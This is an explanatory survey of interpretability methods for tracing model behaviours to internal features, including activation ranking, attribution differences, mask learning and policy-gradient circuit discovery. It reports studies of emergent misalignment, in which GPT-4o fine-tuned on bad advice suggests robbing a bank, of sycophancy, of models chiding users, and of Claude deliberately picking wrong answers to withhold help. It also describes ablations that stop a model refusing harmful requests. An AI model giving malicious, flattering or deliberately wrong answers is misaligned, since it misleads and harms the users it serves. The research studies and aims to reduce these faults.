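Researchers can also change the task so that the behaviour fits into one token. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, did this at Anthropic to study how a model withholds answers from users who intend harm. In free text, the model might refuse, change the subject or give false information, in many different wordings. They therefore used 129 questions with two answer choices and placed a statement of harmful intent before each. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without these statements and 48.1% correctly with them. That is close to the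 50% expected from guessing, so the statements did not make the model reliably choose the wrong answer.

The researchers then looked for the cause in the step that produces the letter. A feature for correct answers was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. They used this feature as a proxy for what the model "believes" and concluded that the model usually still recognised the right answer. But the attention heads that normally carry the right letter forward no longer consistently favoured it. A feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect" interacted with harm-detection features to reduce these heads' attention to the right option. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

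The harm-detection results were less consistent. Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the right option did not reliably restore the correct answers, but strengthening it on the wrong option, to make that option look more harmful, raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over more features and layers.

Encouragingly, "refuse and redirect" is also active in ordinary conversations where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The researchers found similar interactions when users describe symptoms and want a diagnosis, or ask for a fake invoice. They leave open how far the mechanism explains other forms of withholding, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

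A letter may also be a poor guide to what a model would write at length. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models with their written answers to multiple-choice questions. The two matched very poorly, which was a particular concern on sensitive topics, where models are likely to refuse. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives an example of the mismatch from Llama2-7b-Chat. These models are old, but the mismatch may still matter for questions from users who announce a harmful purpose, since a model might refuse to answer them.

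The shortcut suits some behaviours better than others. When Claude picks the wrong letter for a user who intends harm, that choice itself withholds the answer. But if we asked a model to choose between "A: end after the apology" and "B: reproach the user", it would be giving an opinion about reproaching the user, and the features behind that opinion might have little to do with the reproach it adds unprompted.

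### The Attribution Contract

Two analysts can use the same score and still explain different things. Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with an "Attribution Contract" specifying five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE: the *score*; the *conditioning*, or what the analyst holds fixed; the *output* to explain; the *process* by which the model generates it; and the features *eligible* to receive attribution. Anything held fixed still takes part in the forward pass at its actual value, but it cannot receive attribution.

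Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If all earlier tokens are eligible, much of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If the analyst holds the French words fixed and makes only the prompt eligible, most of the attribution goes to "black". Both results are correct, but the first measures the influence of all earlier tokens and the second measures only the influence of the prompt.

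Confusing them leads to what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, which is treating attribution to the model's own words as evidence that the prompt did not matter. When a summary contains an invented fact, an attribution over all earlier tokens may lead mostly to the preceding words of the summary, and an engineer might conclude that the source document played no part. To check this, the engineer has to hold the summary so far fixed and attribute the invented fact to the document alone. The first attribution suggests changing how the model generates text, whereas the second might point to a confusing passage in the source.

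Nguyen measured this effect on 120 questions from a public dataset, using the language model OLMoE. When every token could receive attribution, the model's own generated tokens received 29% of it, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the formatting tokens of the chat template, largely to the one that opens the sequence. Holding the generated tokens fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, and on average only 56% of the top five stayed the same. The answers had at most 16 tokens and the only attribution method was integrated gradients, so these percentages may not apply to longer replies or other methods.

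They also concern input tokens, not internal components. But an SAE feature is active at particular positions, so attributing behaviour to features involves the same choice of which positions to count. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average attribution over only the prompt tokens, so a feature's activity on the completion tokens is not counted.

Input tokens all enter at the start, so integrated gradients should divide the change in the score among them without overlap. But attributions to internal components can overlap, because a feature in an early layer may act by activating one in a later layer. The attributions of both features then include the same influence, and adding them would count it twice. The contract therefore has to specify the layers as well as the positions.

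The analyst can also hold fixed the selections made inside the model. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks, and small changes to the input can abruptly change which ones it selects. In a test on 60 of the questions, Nguyen let the model reselect its experts at each step of integrated gradients. Even with 200 steps, the sum of the attributions differed from the correct total by a median of 47%. Keeping the original selection of experts reduced the median error to 17%.

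The contract also determines what counts as a fair test. For an attribution of a whole completion, Nguyen's rule is to perturb the eligible features and score the *original* text again. Generating a new text would test a different contract. By this rule, an attribution based on the log-probability of one reproach and a steering experiment that counts reproaches in fresh samples measure different things. A feature could score high in the attribution and have no effect in the steering experiment, as the stationery feature would, even if both calculations are correct.

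## Attribution by comparing completions with and without the behaviour

Dupre la Tour and Mossing attribute text that a model has already written to the model's features, then steer the model with the candidate features and grade the new text it writes. Steering can rule out features that mattered to only one wording, as the stationery feature did. Their method developed from an earlier one that ranked features by how active they were.

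### Ranking features by activation

Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with bad advice in eight domains. (This Wang, at OpenAI, is not the one who led the GPT-2 small study.) When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers compared it before and after fine-tuning:

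1. They ran both versions on the same conversations and averaged each SAE feature's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
2. They ranked the features by how much this average had risen, and kept the top 1,000 out of 2.1 million.
3. They steered the original model with each of the 1,000 at a fixed strength and had a judge grade new completions for misalignment.
4. For the 40 features with the largest effect, they tried a range of strengths, chose the highest that left no more than 10% of completions incoherent, and kept the ten best features.

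The strongest of the ten features is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it "toxic persona". Steering towards it made the original model misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the judge flagged no misaligned answers at that level.

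The selection depended heavily on steering, because a large rise in activation was a poor guide to a feature's influence. Wang and colleagues number each feature by its rank in the second step, and the ten best have numbers from 10 to 573. So none of the nine features whose activation rose most made the final list, and only four of the ten were in the top 100.

A feature that changes when fine-tuning makes a model misaligned may not have caused the misalignment. The change may come from the domain of the training data, since fine-tuning on car advice changes features related to cars. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, so that shifts due to the domain cancel. The feature may also have become active as a result of the misalignment. *Emergent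 Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting its persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

The comparison also needs two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, a judge could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. Someone who notices that a deployed model scolds its users may not have a similar model without that behaviour to compare it with.

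### From mean ablation to a formula

Dupre la Tour and Mossing need only one model, as long as it shows the behaviour in only some of its completions of the same prompt. They sample a completion $C$ with the behaviour and a completion $C'$ without it. On the birthday prompt, $C$ might be the apology followed by "Next time, care enough to write the date down", and $C'$ could be the apology alone.

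Let $a$ be the model's activation vector at a middle layer for one token of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over a large set of prompts, and $d$ the direction of an SAE feature, scaled to length 1. The dot product $a\cdot d$ measures how far the activation extends along that direction. Let $L$ be the log-loss of the completion, which is its negative log-probability, so less likely completions have higher loss.

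Mean ablation sets the component along $d$ to its average value and leaves the rest of the vector alone:

$$a\;\rightarrow\;a-\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If this raises the loss, the feature was helping to produce the completion. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the rise by treating the loss as a straight line near $a$. If $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$, a small shift $\Delta$ in the activation changes the loss by about $g\cdot\Delta$. Putting in the shift that mean ablation makes gives the attribution:

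$$L_{\text{ablated}}-L\;\approx\;-(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar{a})\cdot d\big)=\delta$$

One backward pass per completion gives $g$ at every token of the prompt, and each feature's attribution then takes only two dot products. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta$ over the prompt tokens, subtract the average for $C'$ from the average for $C$, and average this difference over many pairs of completions.

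For example, suppose that at the word "again" the activation along a blame feature is 3 above its mean. Suppose also that $g\cdot d$ is −0.4 for the completion that chides and +0.1 for the one that doesn't. Then

$$\delta_C=-(-0.4)(3)=1.2,\qquad \delta_{C'}=-(0.1)(3)=-0.3,\qquad \delta_C-\delta_{C'}=1.5$$

By this estimate, ablating the feature at that token would make the reproach about 3.3 times less likely and the plain apology about 1.35 times more likely. The ratio of the reproach's probability to the apology's would fall by a factor of $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. A feature that helps the model write English might instead have a slope of −0.4 for both completions. It would get 1.2 for each, so the difference would be zero.

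The activation is the same in both calculations because a model reads from left to right, so what it writes later cannot affect its activations on the prompt. Only the gradients differ, so we can distinguish the two completions by comparing attributions but not by comparing activations on the prompt. The attribution difference estimates what made the model likely to chide on this prompt. It doesn't explain why the model chided in one sample and not in the other, since that came down to the random draws.

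Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrast their method with ranking features by gradient alone. A large gradient means that a feature could push the model towards the completion, even if it was not active. Attribution multiplies the gradient by the difference between the feature's activation and its mean, so a feature at its mean gets a score of zero whatever its gradient. They therefore recommend using completions sampled from the model itself, since it makes little sense to ask what caused the model to produce text it didn't write.

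A feature can also get a high attribution because its activation is unusually *low*. If the activation is 3 below the mean and $g\cdot d$ is +0.4, both factors change sign and $\delta$ is again 1.2. Such a feature would discourage the reproach, and the model chides partly because the feature's activation is too low.

Features of this kind seem to exist. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* returned to the activation comparison and examined features that had become *less* active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature whose activation fell most is strongly active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Steering the misaligned models back towards it reduced their misalignment scores to below 1%. However, many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model. OpenAI therefore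 distinguishes features that protect against misalignment from those that drive it. An attribution score alone does not separate the two, so one also has to check whether the feature's activation was above or below its mean.

### When the estimate fails

The formula assumes that the slope stays constant as the activation moves to its mean. If the slope for the reproach weakened steadily from −0.4 to −0.1 along the way, it would average −0.25, and ablation would raise the loss by 0.75, not 1.2. If the activation starts on a plateau, where the slope is near zero, the formula can instead underestimate the effect and miss an important feature entirely.

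*AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of such misses in attribution to a model's components. An attention head may already give nearly all its weight to one token, so a slight change in its inputs has almost no effect, although a large change would. Or a component may have large positive and negative effects that almost cancel, so a small error in the estimate can hide the component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes screening all attention heads with the fast formula, flagging the unreliable estimates with a separate score, and correcting only those by also accounting for how the slope changes.

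Dupre la Tour and Mossing use the plain formula, though they mention refinements such as integrated gradients. They steer only with the features near the top of the list, so steering can reveal features that the formula ranked too high but not those it ranked too low.

### Two case studies

Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions from the model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. To interpret a feature, they looked for the vocabulary tokens its direction most promotes. These included "outrage" for the top feature, "murdering" for the next, and "fraudulent", "hacker" and "satan" for lower-ranked features. The case study on undesirable validation used 148 pairs.

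Next, they steered the misbehaving model away from each feature to test whether the behaviour depends on it, and steered a separate, well-behaved model towards each feature to see if it can cause the behaviour. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two models. In both case studies, more of the features chosen by attribution could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

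This is good evidence that attribution finds influential features more efficiently. It is weaker evidence that the activation method misses them, because that method was designed to screen 1,000 candidates, and six of the ten best features in the earlier study would have fallen outside a top 100. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect attribution's advantage to grow when fine-tuning is broader and changes more features unrelated to the fault, but they did not test this.

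The "provocative" feature had the largest attribution difference in both case studies and the strongest effect on the well-behaved models. The 53% increase in misalignment in the first experiment is presumably in percentage points, since the model had shown no misalignment before steering.

It is odd that one feature leads to both faults, because GPT-5 described the steered completions as "provocative, aggressive, and incendiary", which doesn't sound much like flattery. Perhaps the feature represents a general tendency towards extremes, which becomes excessive agreement when a user seeks approval. Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't explain the overlap and say only that it deserves further attention.

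Steering may also exaggerate what a feature does in normal use. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary of the persona study, calls it a "blunt instrument" because steering hard enough to cause misalignment sometimes made answers incoherent or ended them abruptly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also show how much steering with random features typically changes the behaviour. But *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that having a larger effect than random *directions* is weak evidence for a particular concept, because almost all directions in such a high-dimensional space are nearly unrelated to the behaviour. The provocative feature also had a larger effect than the features with the largest activation differences, which is a more demanding comparison.

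### What a ranked list leaves out

The method produces a list of features from one layer, which contains at most parts of a circuit. It cannot include features that form in later layers, and features within one layer cannot act on one another, so the list contains no chains of cause and effect. If a blame feature were first on the list and a family feature second, we would not know which words of the prompt had activated them or how they led to "Next time".

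Dupre la Tour and Mossing also look only at the prompt. If the model writes "Next time" before anything inside it favours a reproach over an offer of help, the relevant features will be active on the response instead. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, provide some evidence that both the prompt and the response matter. They instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to be sycophantic and then steered it with directions for that trait. Steering on the prompt tokens closed 54.5% of the gap between sycophantic and normal answers, steering during the response closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%. The two interventions also used different directions and layers, so position may not account for all of the difference.

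Their main experiments examined what happens upstream and downstream of such a direction. For refusals, a single direction accounted for most of the effect they tested. Ablating 3,000 connections before layer 15 made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests, and restoring only the activation along the refusal direction reversed 94% of that drop.

The results for sycophancy were different. Steering at every token of the prompt and response reduced the average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7, and letting the intervention act through only 2,998 later connections reduced it to 39.4. These scores help explain how steering works, but they don't show how much of the model's ordinary sycophancy depended on the steering direction. To measure that, the researchers ran the model with sycophantic instructions and replaced parts of its activations with those from a run with the opposite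 instructions. Replacing only the component along the direction removed 30% of the change in the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that component removed 49%, and replacing the whole activation removed 81%.

A direction can therefore steer a behaviour strongly while accounting for less than a third of what normally produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested one model and two traits, so the proportion may well differ for the provocative feature, and we can't infer it from that feature's 40% effect on validation.

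### Learning a mask from whole outputs

Attribution gives each component a score as though the others stayed the same. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) contrasts such linear estimates with methods that learn a mask, a set of switches that determine which components stay on. Training adjusts all the switches together, so it can account for how the components interact.

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, designed a method of this kind for outputs longer than one token. Their components are the individual numbers that the attention and MLP parts of the network output. For each number $z_i$ with mean $\bar{z}_i$, they replace its value with a mixture:

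$$\sigma(\beta s_i)\,z_i+\big(1-\sigma(\beta s_i)\big)\,\bar{z}_i$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts $s_i$ while the model's own weights stay fixed. A component keeps its actual value when its switch is 1 and is mean-ablated when its switch is 0. Raising $\beta$ during training pushes every switch towards 0 or 1, so that each component ends up either in the circuit or out of it.

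The training loss has two terms. The first measures how much the masked model's predictions over the output sequence differ from the full model's. The second is $\lambda$ times the sum of the switches, which penalises large circuits. On a string-copying task, the largest $\lambda$ tested left 2% of the activations on, and the resulting circuit reproduced the full model's predictions badly. The smallest left 30% on, and the circuit reproduced them almost perfectly.

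The researchers applied this to ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to do all ten, then learned a mask for each. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 means that the circuit's predictions match the full model's exactly. These are some of the results:

| Task | Activations kept | Faithfulness | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy |
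|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy the string | 13% | 0.94 | 99% | 100% |
| reverse it | 16% | 0.96 | 96% | 99% |
| write it twice | 20% | 0.95 | 86% | 94% |
| put the second of two strings first | 39% | 0.93 | 73% | 83% |

An answer counts as accurate only if the whole string is right, so small errors at single tokens can add up. Mondorf and colleagues also tested their method on small transformers whose weights they had compiled from a program, so they knew the correct circuit in advance. The method recovered every neuron in that circuit.

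One of their results shows that averaging faithfulness over a whole completion can hide a circuit's failure. When they ran the copying circuit on prompts for the swap task, its average faithfulness over all output tokens was 0.64. A swap changes only the first and last symbols, and at the positions where the two tasks require different tokens, faithfulness was 0.01. The average looked moderate because most of the output was the same for both tasks. A mask for chiding could fail in the same way, by matching the model on the words that only finish a sentence and missing the few where the model starts to chide.

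String editing is also simpler than chiding because every prompt has exactly one right answer. To apply the method to chiding, we would have to train the mask on sampled reproaches, and it would have to reproduce everything about them, including their grammar and spelling. The resulting circuit would therefore contain much that is unrelated to chiding. Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid some of this by subtracting a completion without the behaviour.

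The penalty on size also favours keeping only one of two components when either can do the same job, so the method can miss backups, just as those for the copying heads in GPT-2 small were easy to overlook. Mondorf and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee a complete circuit. Their circuits also depended on the baseline. Ablating components to zero instead of to the mean produced circuits of similar size, but the two versions for a given task shared only 19% to 54% of their combined components.

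Learning masks also takes a lot of compute. It took about 4,700 GPU hours for a model that is tiny by current standards, including the search for good settings and some failed runs. The attribution difference needs one backward pass per completion.

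## Attribution through sampled text with policy gradients

Dupre la Tour and Mossing avoid the problem of random draws by attributing text the model has already written. To attribute the rate at which a model chides, as scored by a judge, we need to know how a change inside the model affects the average score over all the texts it might write.

Suppose a slight change to one component raises the probability of "Honestly" from 0.12 to 0.13. If we repeat a run with the same random numbers, the sampling routine will usually draw the same tokens, and the judge's score won't change. Occasionally it will draw a different token, and the score may jump from 0 to 1. The score of a single run therefore has no useful slope, but the average over many runs changes smoothly because the probabilities do.

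Reinforcement learning, which trains models on rewards for whole answers, has the same problem and solves it with policy gradients. The Alignment Forum post *Circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients* proposes using them to find circuits.

### A dial for every connection

The proposal extends a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). In the ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, each edge (a connection from one component to a later one) is either in the circuit or out of it. EAP-IG instead lets each edge vary continuously between these two states.

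The method needs a normal prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$ without the crucial cue. For example, $x'$ could replace "again" in the birthday prompt with "today". If edge $j$ carries the value $v_j(x)$ in the normal run and $v_j(x')$ in the corrupted run, the later component receives the mixture

$$z_j\,v_j(x)+(1-z_j)\,v_j(x')$$

At $z_j=1$ the edge carries its normal value, and at $z_j=0$ its corrupted one. EAP-IG turns all the dials together from 0 to 1, stops at several points to compute the slope of the target score $S$ with respect to each dial, and averages these slopes:

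$$A_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{\text{all dials at }\alpha}d\alpha$$

One backward pass at each point gives the slopes for every edge. With enough points, the attributions add up to the full difference in score between the corrupted and normal runs.

Averaging over the path can also reveal backup edges. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce a reproach, so that $S=z_1+z_2-z_1z_2$. Removing only one edge from the normal run changes nothing, and the slopes at that point are also zero. But when $z_1=z_2=\alpha$, the slope for each edge is $1-\alpha$, which averages 0.5 over the path. EAP-IG therefore gives each edge half of the credit, so an edge's attribution can differ from the effect of removing that edge alone.

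For a single next token, $S$ is a differentiable function of the dials, so backpropagation gives its gradient. If $S$ is a judge's average score over sampled completions, we need another way to compute the gradient.

### The policy gradient identity

Consider one dial $z$. Let $P_z(y)$ be the probability that the model writes completion $y$ at that setting, and $J(y)$ the judge's score. The average score is

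$$R(z)=\sum_y P_z(y)\,J(y)$$

The judge reads only the text, so turning the dial doesn't change the score of any given completion. It changes only how likely the completion is:

$$\frac{dR}{dz}=\sum_y \frac{dP_z(y)}{dz}\,J(y)$$

We can't compute this sum because there are too many completions. However, the derivative of a logarithm is $\frac{d\log P}{dz}=\frac{1}{P}\frac{dP}{dz}$, so we can replace $\frac{dP_z(y)}{dz}$ with $P_z(y)\frac{d\log P_z(y)}{dz}$. The sum then becomes an average over completions, which we can estimate by sampling. Because the probability of a completion is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum:

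$$\frac{dR}{dz}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_z}\left[J(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{d}{dz}\log P_z(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

To use the formula, we sample some completions and have the judge score them. We then run a backward pass from each completion's log-probability, holding its text fixed, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the random sampling step. Finally, we multiply each completion's gradient by its score and average the results.

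Statisticians call this the score-function or likelihood-ratio estimator. The blog Graduate Descent points out that it also works when some factors of the probability are unknown, provided they do not depend on $z$, because those factors disappear from the derivative of the logarithm. In reinforcement learning, the environment supplies such factors. For example, if a model consults a search engine halfway through its answer, we need gradients for the tokens the model wrote but not for the search engine's reply.

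The identity also gives no attribution to the stationery feature from the earlier example, which made the model write "calendars" instead of "diaries" in its reproach. Turning that feature up makes one reproach more likely and another less likely by the same amount. The judge scores both as 1, so the two changes cancel, though only approximately in a finite sample.

### A toy case

The proposal replaces the ordinary gradient in EAP-IG's final step with this estimate. At each setting of the dials, it samples completions from the altered model and estimates the gradient for every dial. It then averages these estimates over the settings.

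Imagine a version of the birthday prompt on which the model chides half the time, and a single component with a dial $z$ that sets the probability of chiding:

$$R(z)=\mathrm{sigmoid}(-2+2z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{2-2z}}$$

Chiding completions score 1 and all others 0. For simplicity, let the dial affect only whether the model chides and not how it words the reply. The gradient is then the probability of chiding times the slope of its logarithm:

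| $z$ | Probability of chiding | Slope of its logarithm | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 1.762 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 0.269 | 1.462 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The trapezium rule, which gives the two end points half weight, combines the gradients into an attribution:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.210}{2}+0.393+\frac{0.500}{2}\right)\approx 0.374$$

The true change is 0.500 − 0.119 = 0.381, so the three-point estimate is within 2% of it. The gradient at $z=1$ alone would have given 0.500, almost a third too high. This example uses exact gradients, but a real application would have to estimate each one from samples.

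### When the score itself depends on the component

The derivation assumed that the score of a given text stays the same when we turn the dial. The proposal's own score is more general, since it may compare the output of the altered model with that of the original. Such a score depends on $z$ even when the text does not, and the product rule then adds a second term:

$$\frac{d}{dz}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_z}[D_z(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_z}\left[D_z(y)\,\frac{d\log P_z(y)}{dz}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_z}\left[\frac{dD_z(y)}{dz}\right]$$

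The post's gradient formula includes only the first term. In the university lecture *Gradient Estimation II*, Maddison states the general problem for a function that depends on both the random variable and the parameter.

Omitting the second term could cause us to miss an important component. Suppose a model reasons before it answers, and the score is the probability it then gives to the right answer. A component might have no effect on the reasoning but determine that probability. The first term would be zero for this component, and all of its influence would be in the second. The second term is an ordinary gradient, so it is easy to compute, and it is zero when the score comes from a judge that sees only the text.

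The proposal had not been implemented when the post was written. One difficulty was that vLLM, a popular program for generating text quickly, does not let users mix normal and corrupted activations while it samples, and the more flexible alternative was too slow for long texts.

The method also needs a corrupted counterpart for every token the model writes. The proposal is to corrupt each new token before sampling the next, but it doesn't specify how. In a fixed prompt, an analyst can replace "again" with "today", but it is less obvious what should replace "calendars" in a reproach the model has just generated. One solution would be to keep the sampled tokens and corrupt only the prompt. Another would be to use average activations as the baseline, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing do.

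The dials can apply to neurons, attention heads or SAE features. A component can have one dial for the whole text or a separate one for each position. Separate dials could help show whether a blame feature mattered in the prompt or only once the reproach had begun.

### How many samples it takes

Policy gradient estimates are noisy. In the toy case at $z=0.5$, the true gradient is 0.39, but each completion contributes 1.46 to the average if it chides and 0 otherwise. Estimating the gradient with a standard error of 10% would take about 270 completions.

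Subtracting a constant from every score reduces the noise. This doesn't change the expected result, because the probabilities of all completions always add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_z}\left[b\,\frac{d\log P_z(y)}{dz}\right]=b\,\frac{d}{dz}\sum_yP_z(y)=0$$

If $b$ is the average score of 0.27, the same precision takes only about 110 completions. (This constant is also called a baseline, although it has nothing to do with the baseline value of an activation.)

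Real text is much noisier than this because most components also affect wording. Suppose the replies are 200 tokens long and the dial slightly shifts word probabilities at each token in ways unrelated to chiding. If these effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 per token, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.3\sqrt{200}$, or about 4.2. The effects average out to zero over many samples, but in any one completion they can easily outweigh the signal. The number of completions needed rises from 110 to about 2,400. Each setting of the dials requires its own samples, so ten settings might take 24,000 completions.

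On the other hand, the same completions can be used to estimate the gradients of all components at once. This makes the method attractive for an SAE with two million features, but testing so many features risks false positives. With only 100 completions, the standard error in this example is about 0.19. If the errors were independent, the highest estimate among two million features with no effect would be about five standard errors above zero, or roughly 0.9. That is more than twice the gradient of the component that matters, so a list of features ranked by estimated gradient would have mostly noise at the top.

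An alternative is to ablate a component, resample and compare the rates of chiding. With 100 completions at $z=1$ and another 100 at $z=0$, the standard error of the difference is about 0.06, which is small compared with the true difference of 0.381. Variation in wording adds no further noise, because it doesn't affect the judge's score. But each component needs its own new completions, so it would be more practical to shortlist components with policy gradients and resample only for those.

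### Small changes early in a long text

A commenter on the proposal thought it might work but worried about butterfly effects. If one early word can redirect a long chain of thought, a gradient might be a poor guide to what a component does.

The author gave two replies. The first was that if the system is truly chaotic, there is no good way to estimate the expectation. This seems to concede too much, because we can still average over many texts even when each one is unpredictable. Replacing "Honestly" with "Next" changes every later word of the reproach, but the rate of chiding may barely change. The rate is also a smooth function of the dial as long as the token probabilities are. It could still rise and fall several times between $z=0$ and $z=1$, in which case a few points along the path would miss most of the change.

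The second reply was that the components' effects may not be very chaotic, even if the gradient estimate is. The author mentions earlier work in which policy gradients were much less chaotic than differentiating directly through each step, which requires continuous steps. Resampling many completions with and without a component might have even less variance. The toy calculation supports this for a single component, but comparing the methods on real chains of thought would take experiments.

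### Integrated Policy Gradient

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling LLM Reasoning through Integrated Policy Gradient*, implemented and tested a closely related method, mostly on mathematical reasoning. They attribute a reward for the whole answer to single entries of the residual stream at one layer, which they call neurons, or to SAE features. The attribution of component $i$ is

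$$\mathrm{IPG}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{t,i}-h'_{t,i})\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log\pi\big(a_t\mid s_t;\,h'_t+\alpha(h_t-h'_t)\big)\,A\right]d\alpha$$

Here $\tau$ is a sampled completion, $a_t$ is its token at step $t$, and $s_t$ is the text before that token. The model's activations at that step are $h_t$, and their baseline $h'_t$ is normally zero. Like the dials, the number $\alpha$ moves the activations from the baseline to their actual values. The probability the model gives to the token is $\pi$, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better the completion scored than others for the same question.

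The researchers sampled groups of three or five completions per question. They calculated each completion's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group with one right answer out of three has advantages of about 1.4, −0.7 and −0.7. If all three are right, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. They also tried a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a graded score. They used ten steps along the path and averaged the attributions over a set of questions. For the smaller of their two main models, this took two hours on one GPU.

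To test the highest-ranked components, they multiplied each component's activations by a factor at every generation step. A factor above 1 strengthens a component, and 0 silences it. In one question, a lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the model has to work out how many years it will take for the owner to start earning money. The unaltered model answered 12, which is when the owner breaks even. Strengthening the chosen neurons changed the answer to 13, which is correct, while silencing them made the model subtract the running costs twice and answer 20.

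The two main models were Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The tests were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (500 harder problems), AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions at graduate level). These are some of the accuracies for Qwen, in per cent:

| Change to the model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
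| strengthen random neurons | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| add a control vector | 83.9 | 62.6 | 16.7 | 28.8 |
| strengthen IPG neurons | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| strengthen IPG features | 84.8 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 35.4 |
| silence random neurons | 79.2 | 59.8 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| silence the most active neurons | 67.8 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| silence IPG neurons | 10.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
| silence IPG features | 81.7 | 28.8 | 3.0 | 20.2 |

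The control vector is a direction found by contrasting the model's activations on two kinds of prompt. Two further baselines strengthened neurons or SAE features associated with words such as "add" or "wait", which helped Qwen less than strengthening the components found with the policy gradient. The results for Llama were similar, though the gains on GSM8K were smaller. Strengthening neurons in a larger model, Qwen3-14B, raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 76.0%.

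### How strong the evidence is

The gains from strengthening neurons are small. On MATH-500, strengthening IPG neurons raised accuracy by 2.8 points, or 14 more correct answers. On AIME, the rise from 10% to 20% is three more correct answers, but strengthening random neurons gives two more. The choice of reward mattered on GPQA. When Li and colleagues rewarded only a correct final answer instead of using the reward model, accuracy was 26.8%, the same as with random neurons.

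The researchers also replaced the zero baseline with random noise, which should make the attributions much less meaningful. Strengthening the components identified this way still raised GSM8K accuracy to 84.0%, so most of the gain remained. Improved accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the method found the right components.

Silencing separated the two baselines much more clearly. Accuracy on GSM8K was 78.2% after silencing the neurons found with the noise baseline and 10.7% after silencing those found with the zero baseline. But a fall this large may reflect general damage to the model. Llama scored 0% on GPQA after the researchers silenced its IPG neurons, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25%. The model had probably stopped producing usable answers, and a neuron could rank highly simply because the model needs it to write at all. Li and colleagues interpret the steep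 declines as a sign that single neurons serve several purposes.

Attribution of fixed text is the most relevant baseline for judging whether policy gradients are worth the added complexity. The researchers sampled answers, held the tokens fixed and used ordinary integrated gradients to attribute the log-probability of the answer tokens. Strengthening the neurons identified by this simpler method gave scores of 82.9% on GSM8K and 64.4% on MATH-500, compared with 84.6% and 65.8% for policy gradients. Policy gradients did modestly better, but the two methods also had different targets.

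The benefit of integrating along the path is less certain. Policy gradients without integration gave 64.6% on MATH-500. Integration added six correct answers out of 500 on that benchmark and one on AIME.

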